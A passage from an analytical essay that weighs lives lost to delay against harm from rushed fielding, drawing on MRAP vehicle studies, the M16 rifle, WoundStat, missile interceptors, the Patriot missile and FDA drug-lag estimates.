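| One-third of the Humvee rate (Gates, 2008) | Casualties | 67% |
| 6 percent against 22 percent | Killed and injured | 73% |
| Four to five times safer (Marine testimony, 2007) | Not stated, probably casualties | 75–80% |
| Ten times safer (Gates, 2011) | Not stated | 90% |
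| Nine to 14 times less likely to be killed (Carter, 2012) | Deaths | 89–93% |

Armor that turns a death into an injury leaves the casualty count unchanged, so armor should reduce deaths by a larger percentage than casualties. This may explain much of the gap between the early figures and Carter's, although his also include later models and a different war. Applying Carter's range to the 470 deaths in the production scenario gives 418 to 437 lives saved instead of 315 to 376. Changing the assumption about coverage had a far larger effect on the estimate of lives lost to delay.

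### From 40,000 lives to 2,000

In 2011 the Pentagon office that ran the MRAP program estimated that the vehicles had saved as many as 40,000 lives, 10,000 in Iraq and 30,000 in Afghanistan. It told Vanden Brook that it had based the estimate on the number of attacks and of troops inside each vehicle, but it classified the details. By then 4,453 American service members had died in Iraq and 1,526 in Afghanistan, from all causes. If the estimate were right, about 20 times as many would have died in Afghanistan without MRAPs. Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution said the figure seemed high, and noted that Afghan forces were losing only about three times as many people as the Americans. He added that saving "even 3,000" would have made the program worthwhile.

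In *The MRAP Boondoggle* (2012), an essay for Foreign Affairs, the economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan suggested that the office had probably counted everyone who was inside an MRAP during an attack as a life saved. This assumes that every attack on a Humvee kills everyone in it. For many months in Iraq, US forces faced 60 or more attacks a day, and the vast majority hurt nobody.

Gates's figures from 2008 show that such a method can overstate the number of lives saved by more than 30 times. If each of the 150 vehicles attacked carried five people, six of the 750 occupants died, and the office's method would count the other 744 as lives saved by MRAPs. If Humvees were four to five times as deadly, 24 to 30 people would have died in them, so MRAPs saved 18 to 24 lives.

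In 2012 a senior defense official conceded that the estimate of 40,000 lives saved was an overstatement, and the Pentagon replaced it with "more than 2,000" (*Pentagon lowers the estimate of lives saved by MRAPs*). The new figure covers only Afghanistan, so it should be compared with the earlier estimate of 30,000 for that war. It is at least consistent with Carter's ratios, which would imply roughly 150 to 250 deaths in MRAPs in Afghanistan if the vehicles saved 2,000 lives there. Gates responded that nobody could determine how many lives the vehicles had saved, but said in the same statement that they had saved thousands.

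### Comparing units instead of blasts

These official figures all describe what happens once a bomb goes off. Rohlfs and Sullivan studied whether Army units lost fewer soldiers after their vehicles changed. As a condition of releasing the study, *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas US Army Operations* (2013), the Pentagon made them call the vehicles Types 1, 2 and 3 and the country "Theater A." Slides from their earlier talk, *The Cost-Effectiveness of the Army's Medium and Heavy Tactical Wheeled Vehicles* (2010), identify the country as Iraq and the types as light, medium and heavy. In their Foreign Affairs essay, the medium vehicle is the up-armored Humvee and the MRAP is a heavy one.

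The working paper, Rohlfs and Sullivan (2011), describes the data. The Army kept records of vehicles and mileage for about a fifth of its battalions in Iraq over 71 months, from May 2004 to March 2010. The economists matched these to casualty and personnel files, which left 3,673 monthly observations of 424 units. They then fitted an equation of this form:

deaths in a unit in a month = a₁ × light + a₂ × medium + a₃ × heavy + controls + error

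Light, medium and heavy are the numbers of each type of vehicle the unit had. The difference a₂ − a₁ is the effect of replacing a light vehicle with a medium one, and a₃ − a₂ is the effect of replacing a medium one with an MRAP.

The controls make the comparison informative. A separate term for each province in each month accounts for anything that affected all units there, such as a local ceasefire. A term for each unit accounts for its permanent characteristics, such as an unusually dangerous job. With both controls, the comparison shows whether a unit's deaths fell when its vehicles changed, relative to other units in the same province at the same time. Rohlfs and Sullivan ran seven versions with different controls and preferred the three that included unit terms. For infantry, those three give the following changes in monthly deaths per 100 vehicles replaced.

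| Controls besides unit terms | Medium for light | MRAP for light | Difference (MRAP for medium) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth trend over time | −0.084 | −0.094 | −0.010 |
| Province-by-month terms | −0.357 | −0.306 | +0.051 |
| Province-by-month terms and a trend for each unit | −0.427 | −0.275 | +0.152 |

Medium armor reduced infantry deaths in all seven versions, at a cost of $1.1 million to $24.6 million per life saved. The three preferred estimates were $1.1 million, $1.8 million and $9.1 million. The economists compared these with $7.5 million, a common estimate of the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay to prevent one expected death. By that standard, the armor was worth its cost in the first two estimates, which are also the basis for the claim in Foreign Affairs that the Army saved one life for every seven medium vehicles it bought.

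MRAPs saved almost no additional lives compared with medium armored vehicles. A three-year deployment cost about $780,000 for an MRAP and $345,000 for a medium vehicle, so replacing 100 medium vehicles with MRAPs would have had to prevent 0.161 more deaths a month to be worth the money. None of the paper's seven estimates came close to that. In three, infantry deaths were slightly higher with MRAPs. In the other four, the paper reports a clear positive cost, ranging from $15.8 million to $424 million per life saved.

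Artillery, engineer and military police units had results similar to the infantry's, while administrative units, which saw little combat, gained little or nothing from either kind of armor. Armored and cavalry units tended to lose more soldiers after getting MRAPs. The economists attribute this to these units driving trucks on missions for which they had previously used tanks and other tracked vehicles.

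The estimates are less reliable than the number of observations suggests. Multiplying the average deaths in the paper by the sample sizes gives about 131 deaths in the data set, 39 of them in infantry units. The Army was losing an average of 34 soldiers a month in Iraq, or about 2,400 over the period, so the data set covers a fifth of the battalions but only about a twentieth of the deaths. The paper notes that busy units were less able to accommodate the data collectors, which may be part of the reason. With so few deaths, most of the coefficients are statistically indistinguishable from zero, including most of those for medium armor.

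Timing is a bigger problem for applying the study to 2005. The Army's MRAPs began arriving in late 2007, after casualties had begun to fall, so there were few deaths left for better armor to prevent. The average medium vehicle was in a unit that had casualties on 0.443 days a month, compared with 0.101 days for the average MRAP's unit.

Rohlfs and Sullivan tried to adjust for this by multiplying the MRAP effect by four, and got a cost of $1.4 million to $4.1 million per life saved. They called this "very suggestive evidence" that MRAPs would have been highly cost-effective in a more violent period. The lower cost is implausibly low, because across 10,000 vehicles it would mean 87 lives saved a month, and IEDs were killing about 50 people a month at their worst. The higher cost would mean about 29 lives saved a month, which is not far below what the senators' percentages imply. So the study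 most often cited against MRAPs offers some support for having sent them earlier.

### Gayl's objections and the reply

The Foreign Affairs essay started a public argument in the summer of 2012. A spokeswoman for the MRAP office said in *MRAP Money* (Bertuca, 2012) that the economists had not seen hundreds of classified tests or the office's combat data. John Urias, president of the MRAP manufacturer Oshkosh Defense, asked how they could put a value on an American life (Tadjdeh, *The MRAP*). This misses the study's point, because money that buys little safety in one vehicle could save more people if the Army spent it on something else. Breaking Defense's *The Great MRAP Debate* was written by a journalist who had been in an MRAP in Afghanistan when a bomb of about 250 pounds exploded under it. All seven people inside survived, and he credited the truck.

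Gayl made the most detailed case against the study. He told Breaking Defense that for every four to five soldiers who died in armored Humvees hit by IEDs, only one died in MRAPs hit by similar bombs. In his published comment, Gayl (2013) argued that the economists had ignored how each soldier died and whether a vehicle was involved. He wanted researchers to go through the casualty reports attack by attack. He also objected that the economists had left out the rules on vehicle use. In January 2007, for example, the Marine commander for the region had asked for a policy requiring all Marines leaving their bases in Anbar to travel in vehicles with MRAP-level protection, with limited exceptions for Humvees.

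Rohlfs and Sullivan (2013) accepted in their reply, *A comment on evaluating the cost-effectiveness of armored tactical wheeled vehicles*, that an MRAP was safer in a blast, but they denied that this settles how many lives it saved, because troops and insurgents both change their behavior when the vehicles change. Troops who feel safer may take more risks, and insurgents who can't destroy a truck may attack soldiers on foot instead. They had also heard of drivers avoiding dirt roads and bridges that couldn't support an MRAP's weight.

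The economists acknowledged that, after the journal accepted their article, they learned that some units had received MRAPs outside the Army's main tracking system. Their data therefore show none before late 2007, although there were a few. Gayl thought there might have been more than 350. The economists considered this too few to change the result, compared with a peak of 8,500. They also agreed that their findings covered only the Army, in one country and one period, and that they had not tried to measure whether MRAPs helped units accomplish their missions.

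Neither side had the data to settle the matter. Gayl gave no estimate of lives saved. He complained that tactics and strategy were changing, and the economists replied that they had controlled for month and province, but those controls only remove what affected a whole province. If commanders moved MRAPs to the battalions that were about to enter the worst districts, deaths in those battalions would rise as they received MRAPs, and the vehicles would look useless.

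### Why deaths per attack and deaths per unit diverge

How many soldiers a unit loses depends on how often it is attacked, how the enemy attacks and how deadly each attack is. A vehicle's blast protection directly changes only the last of these. Suppose a unit in Humvees loses three soldiers a month, two to bombs under vehicles and one on foot, and that switching to MRAPs cuts the deaths in vehicles by 75 percent. If nothing else changes, total deaths fall by half, from 3 to 1.5 a month. If insurgents respond by attacking foot patrols and deaths on foot double, the total falls only 17 percent, to 2.5, even though the MRAP is still four times safer than the Humvee in a blast.

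Something like this had already happened with up-armored Humvees. Lamb and colleagues report that the share of IED attacks causing coalition casualties fell from more than 50 percent early in the war to less than 10 percent by the fall of 2007, before most MRAPs arrived. Armor, jammers and raids on bomb-makers all helped. But the insurgents set off many more bombs, and American deaths rose until mid-2007. A comparison of deaths per attack would have shown a large improvement during the deadliest years of the war.

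The insurgents adapted to MRAPs as well. In June 2008, *Military adds armor to vehicles as roadside bombs surge* (Baldor and Carter, 2008) reported that bombings with armor-piercing penetrators had risen about 40 percent in three months, while deaths from them had fallen by as much as 17 percent. Deaths per bombing therefore fell by as much as 41 percent, which suggests that MRAPs gave some protection even against a weapon they were not designed to withstand.

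Bigger bombs made MRAPs less safe than their early record suggested, and may be one reason why a fleet with no deaths in 300 attacks later had six in 150. But a division commander in Baghdad told interviewers that larger, more sophisticated bombs also took insurgents longer to build and plant, which gave troops a better chance of catching them. Gayl argued that MRAPs reduced the number of attacks in this way and used up the insurgents' stocks. If he is right, neighboring units with Humvees also became safer, so a study that compares units in the same province would miss part of the benefit. If insurgents instead shifted their attacks from MRAPs to those Humvees, the study would exaggerate the benefit.

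Estimates of lives saved also depend on who got the vehicles. Many of the first MRAPs in Iraq carried bomb-disposal teams, whose training and habits around bombs differ from those of a supply convoy, so their survival record may not carry over to other troops. The Army later gave MRAPs first to units in heavy combat, according to the Foreign Affairs essay. A simple comparison of units with and without them would therefore make the vehicles look less protective than they were.

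The fall in violence can make MRAPs look more effective than they were. In 2007 the United States sent five more Army brigades, Sunni tribal leaders turned against the insurgents, and the Shiite cleric Moqtada al-Sadr declared a ceasefire. Casualties were already dropping when MRAPs began arriving in large numbers that November. Lamb and colleagues note that IEDs caused almost 60 percent of American casualties that month and only 5 percent in December 2008, when 10,000 MRAPs were in the country. A general decline in fighting would not by itself change the share of casualties caused by bombs, so this is better evidence for MRAPs than the falling total. It is not proof, because the military was also using drones and helicopters to hunt the people who planted the bombs.

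### The range the evidence allows

An estimate of 621 to 742 lives saved is too high for the period the senators covered, February 2005 to June 2007, because no factory could have delivered the vehicles in time. If the Pentagon had started its full 2007 program two years earlier, it might have saved 315 to 376 people based on the senators' percentages, or up to about 440 based on Carter's. If MRAPs had given no extra protection against penetrators, which caused 40 percent of IED casualties, the estimate based on the senators' percentages would fall to about 190 to 225. If the Marine Corps had bought only the vehicles its commanders requested, it might have saved 75 to 90 people.

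Any of these estimates could be too high if insurgents had shifted their attacks to other targets. Taken literally, Rohlfs and Sullivan's main result implies that MRAPs saved almost no more lives than up-armored Humvees, but it comes from quieter years and few deaths. The estimates could also be too low, because they stop in June 2007, when almost all the troops were still waiting for MRAPs. The evidence doesn't permit a range much narrower than several dozen to a little over 400 lives. The low hundreds seem most likely if the early orders had led to larger ones.

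Testing caused little of that loss, since it added two months at most. At the death rate of early 2007, two months without a full fleet would have caused 67 to 80 deaths, but the tests probably caused far fewer, because bombings had become much rarer by the time the factories could have built the missing vehicles.

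## What happened when equipment was fielded before it was tested

Whether testing the MRAP was worth even a short delay depends on S, the number of lives that testing saves. The results of the MRAP's blast tests are classified, so they can't be used to estimate S. But the US military has fielded other equipment without finishing the tests, and official inquiries into those programs give some idea of what the missing tests would have prevented.

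### Which failures count

When a weapon fails after a hurried start, troop neglect may be the cause, or the weapon may have a fault that years of testing would have missed. A case therefore counts toward S only if the military hurried the system and skipped or shortened a particular test that would probably have caught the fault.

| Case | Hurried? | Test skipped or shortened? | Would the test have caught the fault? | Recorded harm |
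|---|---|---|---|---|
| M16 rifle in Vietnam | Yes | Yes | Probably | Jams in combat, at least one death |
| WoundStat clotting powder | Probably | Yes | Yes | Blocked blood vessels in pigs |
| Missile defense interceptors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Extra cost, doubtful protection |
| Body armor plates | Yes | Yes | No fault established | None established |
| MRAP rollovers | Yes | None identified | Not applicable | Five deaths by July 2008 |
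| Patriot missile in 2003 | No | None identified | Not applicable | Three deaths |

The rifle, the clotting powder and the interceptors meet the rule.

### The M16's new powder

The Army bought its first M16s in 1963 for airborne troops and special forces. It did little formal testing because the rifle was a light commercial design that it did not expect to issue widely. In 1965 American troops went into combat in Vietnam and asked for large numbers of M16s because of the rifle's firepower. According to the U.S. Army's *Report of the M16 Rifle Review Panel* (1968), this demand "left insufficient time to conduct a thorough testing and evaluation program." In December 1965 the Army approved the rifle for its combat battalions in Vietnam.

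By then the Army had changed the powder in the cartridges. Du Pont could not mass-produce the original powder within the rifle's specifications, according to Time. Engineers at Aberdeen test-fired alternatives between March 17 and April 10, 1964, and in June the Army approved one called ball powder, after its round grains. The engineers had not measured how fast the rifle fired with each powder. Ball powder drove the mechanism harder, and in later tests the rifle fired at nearly 960 rounds a minute, above its design limit of 850. At that speed the bolt assembly could bounce as it closed and keep the rifle from firing, or the next round could fail to feed.

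In trials in 1965 and 1966, the M16 had 11.15 stoppages per 1,000 rounds. A nearly identical Colt rifle with a heavier buffer, the part that cushions the recoil, had 3.02. At those rates, a soldier using 20-round magazines would have a stoppage every four or five magazines with the M16 and every 16 or 17 with the other rifle. The samples were small, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

Measuring the rate of fire in 1964 would have exposed this problem and added almost no time, since the engineers were already firing the rifles. The panel cited this as evidence for a congressional finding that test data did not justify the new powder, though it rejected the finding as Congress had worded it.

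Officials had another chance to catch the fault when Colt, the manufacturer, told a joint military committee about the higher firing rate at a meeting on March 24 and 25, 1964, while the Aberdeen trials were still going on. The Army approved the powder anyway. It later let Colt test new rifles with the old powder, even though the company had warned that more than half would fail the firing-rate limit if they had to pass with both powders. Of the 99 million rounds troops used in Vietnam up to September 1966, 89 million contained ball powder. A measurement in 1964 might well have found the fault without leading anyone to fix it, so p, which covers both finding and fixing the fault, may have been low.

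A supply problem, not the war, led to the choice of powder. The rush began in 1965, when the Army started issuing the rifle widely during the trials that revealed the excessive rate of fire. Colt proposed the heavier buffer in January 1966, and it entered production that December. Withholding the M16 from the combat battalions until then would have delayed it by a year, far longer than measuring the rate of fire would have taken in 1964.

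In the jam that soldiers feared most, the rifle failed to pull the empty case out of the chamber, and a soldier under fire could not easily clear it. The panel blamed these failures on poor cleaning, worn parts, and corroded and pitted chambers. The Marine Corps told the panel that pitting had made about 65 percent of its M16s unserviceable. The panel did not blame ball powder, because these failures became rarer in tests after the switch to it.

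A long trial in a hot, wet climate would probably have revealed the corrosion. The military ran about 250 tests of the M16, but only two in the tropics, where the rifle saw all of its combat. Tests would not have solved the cleaning problem, because the rifle's designer had already identified the need for a special chamber brush by 1963, but the Army did not sign a contract for one until May 1966.

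Nobody has established how many soldiers died because their M16s jammed. *Misfire*, a book by two retired colonels reviewed in Publishers Weekly, includes one case. One of the colonels, who had helped test the rifle, describes a private killed by enemy fire in May 1966 after his M16 jammed. Time magazine considered the jamming less severe than some critics claimed, but serious enough for the Pentagon to order changes to every M16, including about 135,000 in Vietnam.

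The M16 may still have saved more soldiers than its malfunctions killed. The U.S. Army panel argued that issuing the rifle early gave units much more firepower, even with the malfunctions, and helped them repel enemy assaults. But when a congressional team surveyed riflemen in June 1967, about half wanted to trade their M16s for the older M14, mostly because they doubted the new rifle's reliability.

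### A powder that stopped bleeding too well

Uncontrolled bleeding is the leading cause of death on the battlefield, and medics had been disappointed with the clotting products the military sent to war in 2003. Army researchers tested possible replacements on pigs with a cut femoral artery, an injury that ordinary gauze could not control. Ten and 16 percent of the pigs survived with newer versions of the 2003 products. All of them survived with WoundStat, a clay powder that medics pour into the wound, and 80 percent survived with Combat Gauze, a surgical gauze coated with a different clay.

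The Food and Drug Administration cleared WoundStat for sale in 2007, and in 2008 the Army began sending WoundStat and a gauze to the field. The Army planned to send about 270,000 strips of the gauze and more than 17,000 packages of WoundStat, according to the U.S. Army's *Army fields new equipment to stop bleeding*.

The Army had not yet tested what happened after surgeons cleaned out the WoundStat powder and restored blood flow. Researchers had reason to worry because they had found microscopic grains in most of the treated vessels, even after careful cleaning. *Safety Evaluation of New Hemostatic Agents, Smectite Granules, and Kaolin-Coated Gauze*, by Kheirabadi, Mace and colleagues, describes the test that followed. The researchers cut halfway through a neck artery and a neck vein in each of 24 pigs, let them bleed for 30 seconds, and packed the wounds with WoundStat, Combat Gauze or plain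 gauze, using each on eight pigs. Two hours later they cleaned the wounds, stitched the vessels and restored blood flow. After another two hours, clots had blocked seven of the eight arteries and six of the eight veins treated with WoundStat, while all the vessels treated with either kind of gauze were open.

The Army ordered medics to stop using WoundStat in December 2008, while officials were still distributing it. Officials wanted more testing before deciding whether to bring it back, Jelinek reported in *Army halts use of new bandaging item*. The manufacturer's spokesman told Stars and Stripes that the Army's study was inconclusive because physiologists had done it instead of surgeons, and cited an Air Force pig study with more favorable preliminary results. The objection has some basis, since Kheirabadi stitched all the vessels and his doctorate is not in medicine. But clumsy stitching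 would have caused clots in the other groups too, and none of their 32 repaired vessels clotted. The Air Force researchers also recommended more safety studies.

WoundStat meets the rule, although the evidence that it was rushed is indirect. The Army began shipping it about a year after the FDA cleared it, with a known hazard still unresolved. The missing test would certainly have caught the fault, because the Army's own laboratory found the fault when it ran that test.

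Waiting for the result would have done little harm. Each pig needed only a few hours of observation, so the experiment added little to t. More importantly, Combat Gauze was available, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two products in stopping bleeding, so e, WoundStat's advantage over the best alternative, was close to zero. Its defenders could still argue that medics were supposed to use it only where bandages and tourniquets had failed. A patient about to bleed to death might reasonably accept a high risk of a blocked artery.

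### Interceptors built before their flight tests

A presidential directive required the Missile Defense Agency to begin fielding a defense against long-range missiles by 2004. To meet the deadline, the agency started assembling the system from immature technologies and limited its testing, according to GAO's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense*. GAO found in 2006 that the agency was fielding interceptors, the missiles meant to destroy incoming warheads, before it had tested the system from end to end. The performance of some interceptors was questionable because the program had neglected quality control.

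The agency repeated the pattern with a later version of the interceptor. Both flight tests failed, but the agency had already built and delivered 12 interceptors before it stopped in 2011, according to a GAO passage that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes. The second failure revealed a design problem. If the agency had delayed production until the interceptor passed a flight test, it would not have had 12 faulty ones to repair.

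This harm was financial. GAO reported that the cost of the flight tests to confirm the new version rose from $236 million to about $1 billion. At $7.5 million per life, the benchmark Rohlfs and Sullivan used for armored vehicles, the extra $764 million is equivalent to about 100 lives. But the hurry caused only part of that increase. A slower program would also have had to correct the design and repeat the flight tests, though it would have avoided most of the refitting and the break in production. The fault also delayed delivery of the new interceptors, which the hurry was meant to speed up.

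The loss of capability is harder to judge. In early 2016 the Pentagon's testing office said the interceptors could defend the country against a limited attack from North Korea or Iran. GAO replied within weeks that flight tests had been "insufficient to demonstrate" a useful defense, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Both could be right, because the interceptors may have worked even though the tests had not yet proved it.

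The cost-of-delay calculation does not apply to the interceptors, because nobody was dying each month for lack of them and d was therefore zero. Supporters of early fielding can still argue that an interceptor that might not work is better than none on the day a missile arrives.

### Cases that do not meet the rule

Between 2004 and 2006 the Army awarded seven contracts, worth $2.5 billion, for the hard plates that go inside body armor. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Ballistic Testing for Interceptor Body Armor Inserts Needs Improvement* (2011) found that the Army had tested the wrong sizes, measured bullet speeds inconsistently and left weather and altitude tests out of some contracts. As a result, the Army could offer only "limited assurance" that more than five million plates met the standard, according to Safety+Health's *Defense Department report questions safety of body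 armor plates*. Earlier audits had found that 13 of 28 armor contracts did not include a test of the first plates off the production line, the Center for Public Integrity (2011) reported.

An Army official told the inspectors that rigorous tests would take too long to meet urgent wartime needs, according to the International Business Times. The need was real. A 2006 New York Times story, cited by the Center for Public Integrity, reported that 80 percent of the Marines who had died of upper-body wounds in Iraq could have survived with more armor.

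But the inspectors did not establish that any of the plates were defective. An Army spokesman told the International Business Times that the report was about testing procedures, not safety. His claim goes too far, because nobody can vouch for plates without proper tests. Still, the case adds nothing to S unless someone shows that the plates had a fault and that the missing tests would have found it.

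The MRAP's rollovers are not a clear case of harm from skipped testing either. CBS News reported at least 66 MRAP accidents between November 2007 and June 2008, and attributed the nearly 40 rollovers among them to bad roads, weak bridges or driver error. The Associated Press' *Mine-resistant vehicles vulnerable to rollovers* (2008) counted five deaths. The height that protects the crew from a blast also makes the truck easier to tip over, so the rollovers resulted mainly from the design, though haste may have contributed by giving Humvee drivers a truck that handled very differently. MRAPs were still among the vehicles most often involved in serious Army and Marine accidents between 2010 and 2019, according to *Army and Marines Aren't Doing Enough to Prevent Deadly Vehicle Accidents* (2021). But New America's *Understanding the Shocking Death Toll in Military Vehicle Rollovers* (2024) identifies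 the Humvee, which was not rushed into service, as the vehicle in most rollovers.

### The Patriot, which nobody had rushed

The Patriot air defense system entered service before the 1991 Gulf War. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its main task was to shoot down ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, found that Patriot crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight clear successes and one probable success.

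Patriot missiles also shot down two friendly aircraft. On March 24 one destroyed a British Tornado, killing both crew members, and on April 2 another destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot (dates from Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003). The British inquiry found that the Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly had failed. The Patriot system then classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, because its criteria for recognizing such missiles were too broad, as The Register (2004) reported.

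The Defense Science Board attributed part of the problem to a poor match between the Patriot and the war in Iraq. The Patriot ran largely automatically, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, when people cannot react fast enough. But in Iraq, the nine enemy missiles arrived among 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. The Army would have learned little from simulated missile raids about how the Patriot would behave in such crowded skies.

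Even a realistic trial could easily have missed the fault. Two losses in 41,000 flights is one in 20,500. At that rate, a Patriot trial with 1,000 friendly flights would have had about a 95 percent chance of ending without a shootdown. Testers would have needed roughly 61,000 flights for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. They would have done better to count how often the software misclassified a plane as a missile, because such errors must have been more common than shootdowns.

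Part of the problem was already known. The system for telling friend from foe had performed badly in many training exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it properly. As with the M16's rate of fire, people had the information and did not act on it, so more tests would have helped little.

### How large S might be

No inquiry gives a total number of deaths for the three cases that meet the rule, but rough assumptions can indicate the scale. If jams killed one soldier for every thousand of the 135,000 M16s in Vietnam, the total would be 135, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. If medics used 1 percent of the 17,000 WoundStat packages on torn arteries, with two per wound as in the experiment, they would have treated 85 patients. At the rate seen in pigs, about 74 of those patients would have had a blocked artery after surgery. Some might have lost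 a limb or had a stroke, and others would have bled to death without the powder. The interceptors add no deaths to the count.

These are rough values of H, the harm from an undetected fault, and nobody knew p in advance. But p hardly matters here, because delaying for these tests would have done so little harm. Measuring the M16's rate of fire in 1964 would have taken almost no extra time, and holding back WoundStat would have led to few deaths because medics had Combat Gauze. Even with a 5 percent chance of finding a fault that would kill 135 people, S is about 7, which is more than the number of deaths either test would have caused.

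It is far less clear whether keeping the M16 out of Vietnam for a year would have saved lives. The delay would have prevented most of the jams caused by the high rate of fire, but it would also have left soldiers with the slower-firing M14, and nobody has estimated how many would have died as a result.

### Why a list of failures gives no failure rate

An official can't tell from these cases how likely the next hurried system is to fail without also knowing how many hurried systems worked. Ten failures would be half of all hurried systems if the military had hurried 20, but only 5 percent if it had hurried 200. Inquiries seldom look into equipment that works, so the successes are easy to overlook.

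Looking only at failures overstates how often hurried equipment fails. The Army sent out two clotting products at the same time, WoundStat and Combat Gauze. WoundStat failed, but it made up only about 6 percent of the packages, and Combat Gauze passed the safety test. The MRAP blast tests give a better failure rate, two designs out of seven, because every design that entered them is on record. That rate covers only one kind of truck, though, so it is weak evidence about rifles or software.

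An official also needs the failure rate of slower programs, because S depends on how many more faults a longer program would catch. The M16 panel's history of Army rifles suggests that long development does not guarantee a reliable rifle. The M1 Garand, the standard American rifle of the Second World War, originated in a 1919 design, and the Army adopted it in 1936. Engineers still had to redesign its gas cylinder in 1939 and 1940 to reduce malfunctions, and by 1940 the Army had more than 50,000 Garands in use. The previous standard rifle was the Springfield of 1903. Some early Springfields exploded, and the Army did not completely solve the problem until after the First World War. In 1958 the M14, after about ten years of developmental testing, malfunctioned more often than the original version of the M16, which had been in development for less than a year.

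The same history includes false holds. During the Civil War, the Army tested the Spencer repeating rifle only after President Lincoln ordered it to. In 1873 it adopted a single-shot rifle while European armies were rearming with repeaters. Soldiers presumably died because they lacked better rifles, but their deaths do not appear on any list of failures. A comparison based on scandals over rushed equipment is therefore biased against speed.

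A fair study would start with a complete list of urgent and ordinary programs, drawn up without regard to how they turned out. It would count serious faults over the same amount of use and compare systems that were equally new and equally dangerous to operate. Without that last step, the result could be biased in either direction. Officials in a hurry often pick proven technology, as they did with the MRAP, and this lowers the failure rate. But they also send the equipment straight into combat, where faults show up sooner than they would in a peacetime depot.

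### When use in war finds the faults

People who favor early fielding reply that combat is a more realistic test than any proving ground. Faults that troops discover quickly have less time to kill, so H and S are both small. This is a good argument when the fault is easy to see, few people are using the equipment, and the military can readily recall or repair it.

The MRAP's rollovers come close to this, since they are easy to notice. *Officials Strive to Reduce Preventable MRAP Accidents* (Miles, 2008) reports that by July 2008, when only about 7,000 MRAPs were in Iraq and Afghanistan, safety officials were expanding driver training and engineers were working on design changes.

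The M16's jams were just as obvious to soldiers, but the remedy took much longer. Complaints peaked in the fall of 1966, about nine months or more after the Army approved the rifle for its combat battalions. The first investigators concluded that soldiers were not cleaning their rifles properly, which was partly true but drew attention away from the rifle. The new buffer entered production in December 1966, and a chrome-plated chamber, which resists corrosion, followed in September 1967 for 93 cents a rifle. In February 1968 some riflemen in Vietnam still had no chamber brush, although there were enough in the country. Combat revealed the jams quickly, but engineers needed instruments to find the causes, and by then the Army had well over 100,000 rifles to fix.

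WoundStat, by contrast, was simple to recall, because there were 17,000 packages and most were still on their way to the medics. But its fault would have been nearly invisible in the field. A medic would see the bleeding stop and send the patient to a hospital, where a clot some hours later could look like a consequence of the original wound. Defective body armor would also be hard to detect, since a failed plate may not show whether it was faulty or the bullet was too powerful. Combat would reveal a fault in a missile interceptor only during a missile attack on the United States.

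Before equipment is fielded, testers should therefore look for faults that users cannot see, faults that would reach too many users before anyone noticed, and faults that would first appear in a catastrophe. The Army can leave more of the visible faults to be found in the field if someone is there to record them. In the M16's first years nobody had that job, and the panel found that the Army had lacked adequate procedures for learning early from troops how new equipment performed. By 1968 the Army had begun sending a representative with each major new item to stay with the first units that received it and report what went wrong.

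## How drug regulation counts deaths from delay and from haste

Inquiries into military equipment seldom cover the programs that went well, so researchers can't calculate a failure rate from them. Drug regulation is better documented. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has records of when each application arrived, when the agency ruled on it, and whether the drug later left the market. Since the early 1970s, economists and physicians have used such records to estimate the harm from false holds and false approvals.

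### The law of 1962

Until 1962 a company had to show the FDA only that a new drug was safe, and the agency had at most 180 days to object. A law passed that year also required proof that the drug worked, removed the time limit and gave the FDA control over trials on people. Congress acted after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects. Companies had sold it in more than 40 countries, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution*. But the FDA had kept thalidomide off the US market under the old law, so the disaster is a better argument for reviewing safety than for requiring proof of effectiveness.

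The economist Sam Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, studied how the new requirements affected the number of new drugs. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many they would have introduced without the law, Peltzman fitted an equation to data from 1948 to 1962. It predicts the number of new drugs from earlier prescription sales, earlier spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. It predicts about 41 a year after 1962, so Peltzman attributed the whole drop to the law.

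Peltzman's equation has four coefficients estimated from only 15 years of data. The number of new drugs had also fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. The equation accounts for nearly all of that fall, but some other cause may already have been at work. A comparison with Britain provides a partial check. The ratio of new drugs introduced in the United States to those introduced in Britain fell from 1.13 in 1960 and 1961 to 0.52 from 1966 to 1971. That drop of 54 percent is close to Peltzman's 60 percent.

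Peltzman measured the loss in money. He estimated what the missing drugs would have been worth to consumers, subtracted what they saved by not buying useless ones, and found a net cost equal to a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases. His article leaves safety aside. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976) put the net cost at $300 million to $400 million a year and described it as preventable sickness and death. Charles Hooper and David Henderson, quoted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, blame the law for "six decades of lost lives." Counting those deaths would require knowing what the missing drugs would have treated and how well, which nobody can know about drugs that companies never developed.

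### The invisible graveyard

Deaths from delay are easier to estimate for drugs that existed and reached Europeans before Americans. Critics of the FDA call this wait the drug lag. In FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), the economist Alex Tabarrok argues that newspapers report on the victims of a bad drug, while those who die for lack of a good one lie "in an invisible graveyard," told by their doctors only that nothing more can be done.

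The clinical pharmacologist William Wardell compared American and British drug approval dates in the 1970s. Regulation's *Rx* (1979) notes that Britain suits the comparison because its standards of medical practice are similar to America's. The deaths from a lag are the same L as in the armored vehicle calculation, and t is the gap between the two approval dates.

Wardell estimated in 1978 that the beta-blocker practolol, which slows the heart, could save 10,000 American lives a year. By then its British manufacturer had withdrawn it from general use because it damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of the abdomen. A simple comparison of approval dates would count both practolol and thalidomide against the FDA, even though both drugs harmed patients.

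Other beta-blockers were safer than practolol, so the argument for approving one sooner still holds. When the FDA approved timolol for heart attack survivors in 1981, it said the drug might save up to 17,000 lives a year. A column in The Patriot Post (2011) concluded that as many as 100,000 people might have died during the wait, which implies a wait of about six years at 17,000 deaths a year.

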